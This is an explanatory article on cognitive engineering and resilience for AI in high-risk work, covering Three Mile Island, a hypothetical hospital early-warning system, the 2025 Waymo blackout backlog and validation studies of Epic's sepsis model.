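# Cognitive engineering for resilient AI in high-risk work

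## Cognitive engineering and high-risk work

Cognitive engineering is the study of how people notice, judge, decide and plan in demanding work, and the design of technology to fit how they do it. It took shape between the 1960s and the 1980s, largely around nuclear power, as automatic control turned machine operators into supervisors. It now covers AI as well, because AI systems do part of the noticing and judging in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms, and people have to work with the results.

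A high-risk work domain is a field of work in which errors can kill, injure or cause major damage. Common examples are intensive care, aviation and nuclear power. Cognitive engineers mostly study work in which people monitor a changing hazard, largely through instruments. Danger alone does not make work hard to think about. A window cleaner on a tower, for example, faces a hazard that is in plain view and stays where it is.

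### What makes the work hard

Time pressure is the most obvious difficulty. A reactor or a patient in shock keeps changing while people work out what is wrong, so waiting is also a decision. The data are also uncertain because sensors fail, readings may be hours old, and different faults can produce the same reading.

Goals can also conflict. A crew low on fuel wants to land soon but also to avoid the storm over the nearest runway. A doctor who gives fluid to raise a patient's blood pressure may overload the lungs. The processes are coupled, meaning that an action in one place affects others, often after a delay and out of sight. The events that matter most are rare. An operator can spend a whole career without a serious accident, so operators learn least from experience about the cases with the highest stakes.

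These difficulties compound. One fault in a coupled process can set off dozens of alarms. Operators don't have time to sort through them, and they have had little practice because such events are rare.

### Three Mile Island

The formative case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but it then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

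Emergency pumps came on automatically. But the operators had learned to hold the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure. They feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was no longer covered by water and was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

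The cut looks absurd only to someone who knows about the valve. The panel displayed pressure and temperature, but the operators had to combine the two readings to tell that the cooling water was turning into steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the minor ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments ran off their scales.

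The trap was already known. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency flow. That reactor was running at 9 percent power and came to no serious harm. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactor systems urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none.

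Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980). They built a full-scale mock-up of the consoles from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through what it had done. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The operators had made 800 changes to the labels on controls and displays. Simulation took up 5 percent of training time, although the investigators considered it the best way to learn diagnosis.

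They concluded that the errors came from equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training, and not from deficiencies in the operators. The President's Commission was more guarded. It called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also described what had led the operators to act as they did. The counts of hidden displays and relabelled switches show that the control room was poorly designed, but not which defect caused which error. The valve light is better evidence because we can trace how the display led to a false belief and how that belief led to the damage.

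### Where the field came from

The research predates this accident, although popular accounts sometimes date the field from it. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer, headed the Electronics Department at Risø, the Danish national laboratory, from 1962, according to the Technical University of Denmark's *Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) describes how the department's researchers learned from the introduction of a prototype digital console in a research reactor, watched professionals trace electronic faults and run a conventional power plant, and analysed more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries.

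Rasmussen was concerned with the work that automation leaves to people. Designers of an automatic control system cannot foresee every situation, so its rules will eventually prove inadequate, and its human supervisors will have to diagnose the problem and improvise. A computer can support them only if it presents its results at the right step in their reasoning and in a form that suits that step, so the designer has to predict how they will reason. In a 1986 passage reproduced in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (2017), Rasmussen warned that a wrong prediction may leave operators worse off than they were with the old equipment. His work later contributed to cognitive work analysis, a framework for modelling the purposes and constraints of work.

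The psychologist Donald Norman came to similar questions from everyday devices and computers. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) uses the term for a kind of applied science that brings knowledge of the mind to the design of machines. His central idea is that two gaps separate a person's goals from a physical system. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the controls allow. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state the system displays and what the person needs to know.

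Norman's own refrigerator had both gulfs. Its two controls were marked "freezer" and "fresh food", but each affected both compartments, and he had to wait 24 hours to see the result of a change. He suspected that the two controls operated a single thermostat and a single cooling mechanism, and thought the task would have been much easier with a correct picture of that mechanism. The valve light at Three Mile Island left a similar gulf of evaluation. The operators needed to know whether water was escaping, but the light showed the state of an electrical command, so they had to infer what the water was doing.

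A third line began with the psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who introduced the name "cognitive systems engineering" in the early 1980s. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their founding paper, contrasts the approach with earlier studies of people and machines, which had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. Some researchers use "cognitive engineering" and "cognitive systems engineering" interchangeably, but cognitive engineering in Norman's sense supports the thinking of an individual user, whereas cognitive systems engineering treats the people and machines together as one unit. An AI system for dangerous work needs both approaches, so that one tired nurse can read its display correctly and the division of work works for everyone who depends on it.

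### The joint cognitive system

Hollnagel and Woods called a system cognitive if it pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. People plainly meet this definition and machines might, but Hollnagel and Woods wrote that a person and a machine together definitely do. A joint cognitive system is therefore the people and machines that do a piece of cognitive work, analysed as one unit.

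In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods showed what follows from the change of unit, using an imaginary computer consultant of the kind AI developers were then building. The user starts a session, the machine prompts for data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Its developers judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. Woods found that this design leaves the person two jobs, fetching data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

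The second job is harder than it looks. The user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's output. Woods feared that users would come to always reject the output, or would never override it because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer were too serious. A user could solve each problem independently and compare answers, but that means doing the work twice. Spotting a wrong answer also takes expertise, which users may lose if the machine solves the problems day to day, one of the "ironies of automation".

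Woods proposed a different criterion, that the person and the machine together should do better than either alone. He drew on models that he and others had built of two decision makers in series, an automatic monitor that raises an alert and a person who checks it. In these models the pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alert and on the person's workload and habits of checking. Woods concluded that a machine's output serves better as evidence for the person to weigh than as a verdict to accept or reject.

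Woods wanted to know where the existing combination of people and equipment goes wrong before deciding what to build, whereas a developer who thinks only about the machine sees that human diagnosis is imperfect and builds a machine that diagnoses. If people fixate on their first explanation, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the closed valve, a machine that offers a single answer may narrow their thinking further. A tool that brings up alternatives they have neglected would help more.

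Unlike the imaginary consultant and the model of a two-stage monitor, a case from medicine offers some field evidence for the argument. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a study by Beede and colleagues of a deep-learning system that detects diabetic eye disease. Under controlled conditions, the system was about as accurate as human specialists. In clinics in Thailand, it proved unusable because of problems with the surroundings and the organisation of the work that came to light only there. One such failure cannot establish how common they are, but it does show that a test of the algorithm can miss them completely.

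The older view of people as parts of work systems appears in the title of Rasmussen's (1974) *The human data processor as a system component*, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still found it widely shared. They trace it to a mechanical analogy at least as old as Newton. Even researchers who reject this view often define the joint system too narrowly. According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), current models of human-automation interaction tend to pair one person with one machine, whereas responding to a pandemic or a wildfire involves several teams with many tools. Evaluating a design requires deciding who and what belongs to the joint system, because a design that helps a bedside nurse can look worse once the doctor she calls is included.

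### Four forms of AI

What is left for people to do depends a good deal on the form the AI takes. A predictor estimates how likely an event is and outputs a number or an alert. People must then work out what it means for the case and what to do about it. A recommender, such as Woods's consultant, goes further and proposes a diagnosis or an action, like starting an antibiotic.

A conversational assistant, today usually a large language model, answers questions and drafts text, such as a summary of a patient's night. The user must ask a good question and judge a fluent answer, including what it leaves out. An acting agent carries out steps itself, such as ordering a blood test or changing the rate of a pump. People set its goals and limits in advance, and afterwards need to be able to find out what it has done and stop it.

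Real products mix these forms, and their labels are a poor guide to which forms they include. A predictor that automatically orders tests above a certain score is an agent from the laboratory's perspective. The forms also can't be ranked neatly from safe to dangerous, since a predictor that only raises alerts can still do harm when it fails to raise one, if staff have come to treat the absence of an alert as good news.

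Machine learning complicates all four. The National Academies committee pointed out that most established methods for specifying decision-support systems assume the software performs the same way every time it is used. Systems that learn from data can fail on inputs only slightly different from those in their training. This form of brittleness may leave people with work that nobody planned for them.

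### A hospital ward at night

An imaginary medical ward has 28 beds. Its patients need hospital care but not intensive care. Now and then one of them gets worse quickly, from an infection, a bleed or failing lungs, and treatment is more likely to work if staff notice early. Nurses measure pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen about every four hours.

The hospital has added an AI early-warning system. It uses those measurements, laboratory results and the patient's age to predict the risk of cardiac arrest, emergency transfer to intensive care or death in the next 12 hours, which it expresses as a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score whenever new data enter the record and sends an alert to the nurse's phone when the score passes a threshold.

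Several people use the same score for different decisions. The bedside nurse, who has seven patients at night, decides whether to check on a patient now. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, reads the whole list at handover, when she assigns patients. A junior doctor covering this ward and three others uses the score to decide whom to see first. The rapid response team, intensive-care staff who come when a ward calls them, wants to know how fast the score has risen.

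When the alert arrives at three in the morning, the nurse is already dealing with a beeping infusion pump, a confused patient climbing out of bed, an antibiotic that is due and a call from the emergency department about an admission. The nurse also knows things that are not in the score. The patient being scored may have just walked to the toilet and back, or the oxygen sensor may keep slipping off a cold finger.

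Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, shows why the ward has to be the unit of analysis. Let s be the share of deteriorating patients for whom the system raises an alert in time, a the share of those alerts on which staff act in time, and u the share of the remaining patients whom staff notice in time without an alert. The share that the ward catches is then

s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose that the system flags 80 percent of deteriorating patients, that staff act on 60 percent of those alerts, and that they notice a quarter of the patients it misses. The ward catches 53 percent of deteriorating patients, 48 percent through alerts and 5 percent without them. The developer then lowers the threshold, and the system flags 90 percent but also raises many more false alarms. Busy nurses come to act on only 45 percent of the true alerts. The ward now catches 43 percent of deteriorating patients,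 although the system detects more of them.

If the threshold stayed the same and staff acted on 90 percent of the original alerts, the figure would be 77 percent, with no change to the model. The last term can also change. If nurses check on quiet patients less often because the system is monitoring them, u falls, and the ward misses patients it used to catch without any software.

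## Resilience and brittleness

The figures for the imaginary ward describe an average night. On a bad night, with two nurses off sick and every bed filled by influenza patients, staff might act in time on only 30 percent of the true alerts and notice only 10 percent of the patients the system misses. The software still flags 80 percent of deteriorating patients, but the ward now catches 26 percent of them instead of 53 percent, and more patients than usual are deteriorating.

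A ward that is trustworthy under stress has to keep meeting its most important goals when conditions go beyond what its designers planned for, even if it performs less well than on a quiet night. Staff need to see trouble coming early enough to act. They also need a way to respond, such as a colleague they can borrow or permission to drop less urgent work.

### What reliability measures

Engineers usually describe the dependability of equipment by its failure rate, the number of failures divided by the hours of operation. The inverse is the mean time between failures. If the ward's software stops working four times in a year of 8,760 hours, its mean time between failures is 2,190 hours. If failures also occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of getting through a 12-hour night without one is

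e^(−12/2190) ≈ 99.5 percent

In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) apply both measures to AI, together with methods from resilience engineering and the study of human error. They try out their framework on system status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data are good evidence of whether a service was available but poor evidence of whether its answers were right. For example, if the laboratory changed its units and every score came out too low until morning, the ward's software would still log 12 hours of successful operation.

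The average also hides timing. Four failures on quiet nights and four failures during an influenza wave give the same 2,190 hours.

### Four senses of resilience

People often use "resilience" to mean different things. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, Woods (2015) sorted these meanings into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Each leads to different research and differs from reliability.

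Rebound is the return to normal after a disruption. Two hospitals that each lose their software every 2,190 hours on average have nearly identical mean times between failures, even if one restores it in ten minutes and the other takes two days. A quick return is useful only if the old normal was sound. For example, restarting a model that fails to detect a new kind of infection does not fix that failure.

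Robustness is the ability to keep performing under disturbances that the designers foresaw. For example, the designers of software that computes scores from blood tests know that laboratory results often arrive late, so they have the software reuse the last value. This probably improves its reliability record, but that record covers only past performance, whereas robustness concerns a particular disturbance, including one that has yet to occur. Protection against one disturbance can also create a weakness to another. If the laboratory's computer is down for nine hours, the software keeps producing normal-looking scores from yesterday's blood results.

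Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch when a surprise challenges its limits. Suppose a coach crash fills a ward with injured people, whom the hospital never meant its patient-scoring software to score. The charge nurse ignores their scores, borrows two nurses from a surgical ward and asks the rapid response team to walk round every hour. The software has not failed by the usual count, but no one could have learned from even a perfect reliability record whether the ward could do this.

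Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over years, as patients, staff and software change. Woods attributes it to how a network is organised. A hospital might let the ward change its alert threshold without waiting for the vendor, and have its nurses regularly practise judging patients without a score. A hospital's long record of reliability is weak evidence of sustained adaptability, because it may since have replaced the software and half the staff.

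A short guide for military planners, Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, draws the central distinction between robust systems, which continue to function as intended, and extensible ones, which stretch to support new needs. It makes sense to reserve the word "resilience" for graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability, since robustness already has a name. Resilience is then the ability to keep adapting when events exceed what the designers foresaw. The working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* includes adjustments that a system makes before a disturbance as well as during and after it.

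### The edge of the envelope

Graceful extensibility has become a theory of its own, which assumes that resources are finite and that change never stops. Because resources are finite, every unit, such as a nurse, a program, a ward or a whole company, has a competence envelope, the range of situations it can handle as designed. Constant change keeps producing events at the edge of that envelope, however far designers extend it.

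Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses the term "model surprise" for an event that falls outside the picture of the world on which people built the system. Such an event need not be rare. Woods also thinks that most systems are more brittle than those in charge of them realise, partly because staff quietly make up for the systems' weaknesses.

A unit reaches saturation when current demands use up its capacity to respond. No unit has enough capacity for every surprise, so one that is close to saturation needs help from neighbouring units, which can also make things worse. Woods cites a study of hospitals in which departments protected themselves from saturation in ways that sometimes left other departments less room to adapt. For instance, a ward that refuses new patients limits its own workload but leaves more patients waiting in the emergency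 department.

He describes three ways systems break down at the edge. In decompensation, problems cascade faster than the system can respond. Units work at cross-purposes when each does what makes sense locally but harms the system as a whole, as with the ward that closes its doors. An organisation can also get stuck in outdated approaches, continuing to use a method that once worked despite growing evidence against it.

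Brittleness can be illustrated with a graph whose horizontal axis shows the difficulty of cases, in ten steps with equally many cases in each, and whose vertical axis shows the share handled well. The line for a brittle system stays at 95 percent for the first eight steps, then drops to 20 percent for the last two. The line for an extensible system starts at 90 percent and falls steadily to 74 percent at the eighth step. At that point the staff call for help and reorganise the work, and the line levels out at 72 percent for the two hardest steps.

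Both systems average 80 percent. A test that left out the two hardest steps would make the brittle system look much better, at 95 percent against 82. Joint activity testing, which measures how people and AI perform together as cases become harder, can produce such curves for real systems.

The levelling out of performance matters as much as its slow decline. A system that only gets worse slowly has no new means of coping, and its performance may still fall to zero. Woods's extensible system brings in new resources, relationships and priorities, so it works differently beyond the edge than inside it.

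### How a queue saturates

Saturation is the part of the theory that is easiest to show with arithmetic. If ten remote operators answer questions from driverless cars and each clears 20 requests an hour, the team can handle 200 an hour. A normal day's load of 150 an hour would leave a quarter of that capacity spare.

Then something happens across the city and requests jump to 400 an hour. The backlog grows by 200 an hour. After 30 minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait half an hour, because the team needs that long to clear the 100 ahead of it. In general, with r requests arriving per hour and capacity for c, the wait after t hours is

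(r − c) × t / c

At double the capacity, every minute of surge adds a minute of waiting. No operator has slowed down or made a mistake.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. Once requests fall back to 150 an hour, the team reduces the backlog by only 50 an hour and needs two hours to clear it. Calling in five more operators during the surge would raise capacity to 300 an hour, which is still too little. The team has to call in more than five or reduce the number of requests, for example by taking cars off the road. The average for the whole day hides the problem because, at about 155 requests an hour, it is well below the team's normal capacity of 200.

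In this simple model, waiting has no effect on demand. But if a waiting car blocks the car behind it, and that car also asks for help, waiting makes the queue longer.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

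Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote agent to confirm, and the agent sends advice without driving the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

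This is similar to the calculation for the ten operators. Each car did roughly what its designers intended, and any one of them, alone at a dark intersection, would probably have received a response and driven on. But an unexpected number of cars sent requests at once. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and described an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended it on Saturday evening, after the mayor had called the company to say that robotaxis were blocking emergency vehicles.

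Waymo has not published the number of agents on duty that day. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles. If each agent handled a hypothetical 20 requests an hour, 70 agents could handle 1,400 an hour. The San Francisco cars alone would exceed that if each requested help once every 40 minutes.

At a city hearing in March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the city had about 1,000 of the cars, so the number more likely counts stoppages. According to the authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One robotaxi held up an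 ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, making the company harder to reach. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes a Fast Company investigation.

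This case shows all three of Woods's patterns. The remote team fell behind a cascade of requests. Stopping to ask was cautious for a single car but harmful to the city around it. A routine from when the fleet was small had stayed in place as the fleet grew.

Saturation is one of several proposed explanations. Experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone service, which would have cut the cars off from the agents. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* also attributed delays partly to the outage's effect on local connectivity. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that the cars rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo managed its queue badly. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis.

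These causes can work together, since an agent who keeps losing the connection clears fewer requests an hour. But nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo repeated the backlog explanation to the state regulator but declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. The case supports the claim that saturation occurred and did harm, but we can't determine from it the load at which the system failed.

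Waymo's remedy was to notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals need not request remote help. That makes the fleet more robust to blackouts. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. This spare capacity would also help with surprises other than blackouts.

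Other surprises followed. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). If so, Waymo had become better at anticipating trouble, although its cars had met another situation they couldn't handle. Because the details differ each time, fixing the last failure doesn't amount to sustained adaptability.

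### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few errors, which they called high-reliability organisations. The name is a little misleading, because their findings are more about how people behave while nothing is failing than about the mean time between failures.

In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich draws on a 1999 review by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld that names five practices of high-reliability organisations. These organisations are preoccupied with failure, and even treat a lack of near misses as a sign that nobody is looking hard enough. They are reluctant to accept simple explanations, and keep people with different expertise around to offer rival ones. A small group always has a detailed picture of current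 operations. Teams rehearse improvisation. Authority goes to whoever has the relevant expertise, so anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work.

According to the theory of graceful extensibility, a unit near saturation needs help, and these practices suggest how that help becomes available. On the ward, a nurse who finds a patient deteriorating despite a score of 12 would report it even if the patient recovers, and someone would ask what the software had missed. The charge nurse could suspend the alerts without first calling the IT department. Staff would have practised working a night without scores before they had to do it.

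Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, about ten for every correct match. Officers at an event can check each match with some care, but an officer with a body camera who is facing a possibly armed person cannot. The same software may therefore be acceptable at events and dangerous in a body camera. A night nurse with seven patients is somewhere between these officers in how carefully they can check an AI's output.

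The evidence for the five practices is weaker than their popularity suggests. The researchers picked organisations with good records and asked what they had in common. Organisations with bad records might have followed some of the same practices, and good equipment or generous budgets may explain part of the success.

### Can anyone measure resilience beforehand?

A similar doubt applies to resilience as a whole. People call a hospital resilient if it copes with a disaster and brittle if it collapses, so the label restates the outcome and explains nothing. Some of the theory's own wording is open to this complaint. Woods defines graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, and brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. In the abstract of his plenary lecture for the IEEE CSS, the control engineers' society, he goes further and claims that all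 adaptive systems at all scales must have this capacity. It is hard to see what observation could count against that claim, since any system that survives can be said to have had enough of the capacity.

*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) argues that resilience is a capability for future action and that it is a mistake to treat it as a state that a system has reached. By itself, this doesn't answer the objection that we discover resilience too late, because a capability may also show only when disaster strikes.

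Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing remaining capacity with current and upcoming demands. Both can be estimated in ordinary units, such as requests per hour, before anything goes wrong. On a normal day, the ten operators could handle 50 more requests an hour, but a citywide surge would add 250. If a car can safely wait five minutes, waits would reach that limit five minutes into the surge. If off-duty operators take 45 minutes to log on, they would be too late to prevent unsafe delays. Only pausing service early would do so. A drill would show how soon waits reach the limit and how long off-duty operators take to log on.

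The blackout was also more foreseeable than it may look. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency planning that allows for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. Cummings told Axios that a power cut in California "is not an edge case". Waymo had been through smaller outages and could have used them to estimate how often a car requests help at a dark signal. Multiplying that rate by the fleet size would have given at least a rough warning.

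Some organisations test their resilience in practice as well as calculating it. Woods describes operators of critical digital services who accept small failures, even at busy times, because they learn which skills and tools help when a system is near its limits. Some deliberately inject faults into running systems. A hospital can't do this while treating patients, but it can switch off the scores in a simulated ward and time how long staff take to notice. Koopman wanted Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

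Part of the objection still holds. A drill tests only a surprise that someone anticipated, and spare capacity is only a proxy for the ability to use it well. In most of the cases behind the theory, researchers also already knew the outcome when they explained it. A stricter test would rank hospitals on spare staff, time to get help and performance in drills, record the ranking, and then compare it with how the hospitals perform in the next emergency.

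## What software performance and cybersecurity can assure

A hospital has to decide whether its AI early-warning system is safe before switching it on. The vendor will usually offer a report of the model's test scores and a statement of how well the software resists attack, and a busy hospital may mistake these documents for proof of safety.

The hospital needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers set out the justification in an assurance case, called a safety case when it deals only with safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how such a case works. The claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, and the evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. An argument uses the evidence to support small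 claims, and the small claims to support one main claim. Writing this down makes unsupported steps easier to find.

### From test scores to a safe ward

For the imaginary ward, the argument from performance runs as follows:

1. The model scored highly in tests.
2. The tests represent the patients and conditions on the ward.
3. So the model will perform well on the ward.
4. If the model performs well, care on the ward is safe.
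5. So care on the ward is safe.

Even the high score needs a closer look, because the event is rare. Suppose that the model flags 90 percent of the patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 percent of those who will not (its specificity). Two percent of patients deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate and the model flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. That makes 116 alarms, of which 98, or about 85 percent, are false. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

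sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who will deteriorate. If a vendor tested the same model on a sample in which 20 percent of patients deteriorated, 69 percent of its alarms would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, and the nurses' experience would be completely different.

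Real figures are similar to the invented ones. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied software from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software ran silently at three hospitals around Boston, so no alert could influence treatment. Its sensitivity was 62 percent, its specificity was 87.6 percent, and sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of hospital stays. At those rates, 14.5 percent of its alerts were correct.

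That figure counts each stay once, although the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, only about 4 percent of alerts were correct. The area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

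Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. The model was the same in all three calculations, so its measured performance depended on how the researchers counted alerts and how the hospital would deliver them.

### Tests that measure something else

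Epic's sepsis software shows how the second premise, that tests represent the ward, can fail. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The software missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

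Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained this result in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a different definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. People often cite the result as an example of distribution shift, which may also have contributed. Distribution shift occurs when a model is used on cases that differ from those on which its developers trained or tested it.

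The dispute matters to a nurse because even an accurate alert has little value if a doctor is already treating the patient. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it can't catch any of the 67 percent of patients whom the software had already missed.

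In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the software silently on nearly 200,000 visits and stays at nine hospitals. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they scored it against.

The choice of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Under the definition that gave an overall AUC of 0.89, the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A ward like the imaginary one receives many such patients, so the lower figure is more useful to its charge nurse.

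Independent studies sometimes confirm a vendor's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent studies of several Epic models. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive care or death and is the closest real counterpart to the ward's software, had a pooled AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own figures. A model whose AUC matches the vendor's figure can still produce many false alarms. In one of the reviewed studies, at a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients, only 6 percent of alerts were correct.

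### When the patients change

The arrival of COVID-19 is a better candidate for distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, but the first sepsis model raised 43 percent more alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

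The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Even correct alerts can be a burden when staff are short, and the hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, which may call for different treatment from COVID-19. The model may therefore have become less useful without becoming less accurate. No test from 2019 could have settled this, and nurses were the ones who noticed that something had changed.

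### How much testing is enough

Even if the tests represent the ward, the hospital must still decide how many it needs. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a preprint, gives the usual statistical rule. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the software misses fewer than one in 1,000 deteriorating patients, the hospital would have to see it catch 3,000 in a row. If 2 percent of patients deteriorate, that would take about 150,000 patients. A single miss would increase the number required.

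More dangerous systems need far more testing. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft to be so unlikely that none occurs in the whole life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one per billion hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Showing such a low failure rate by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

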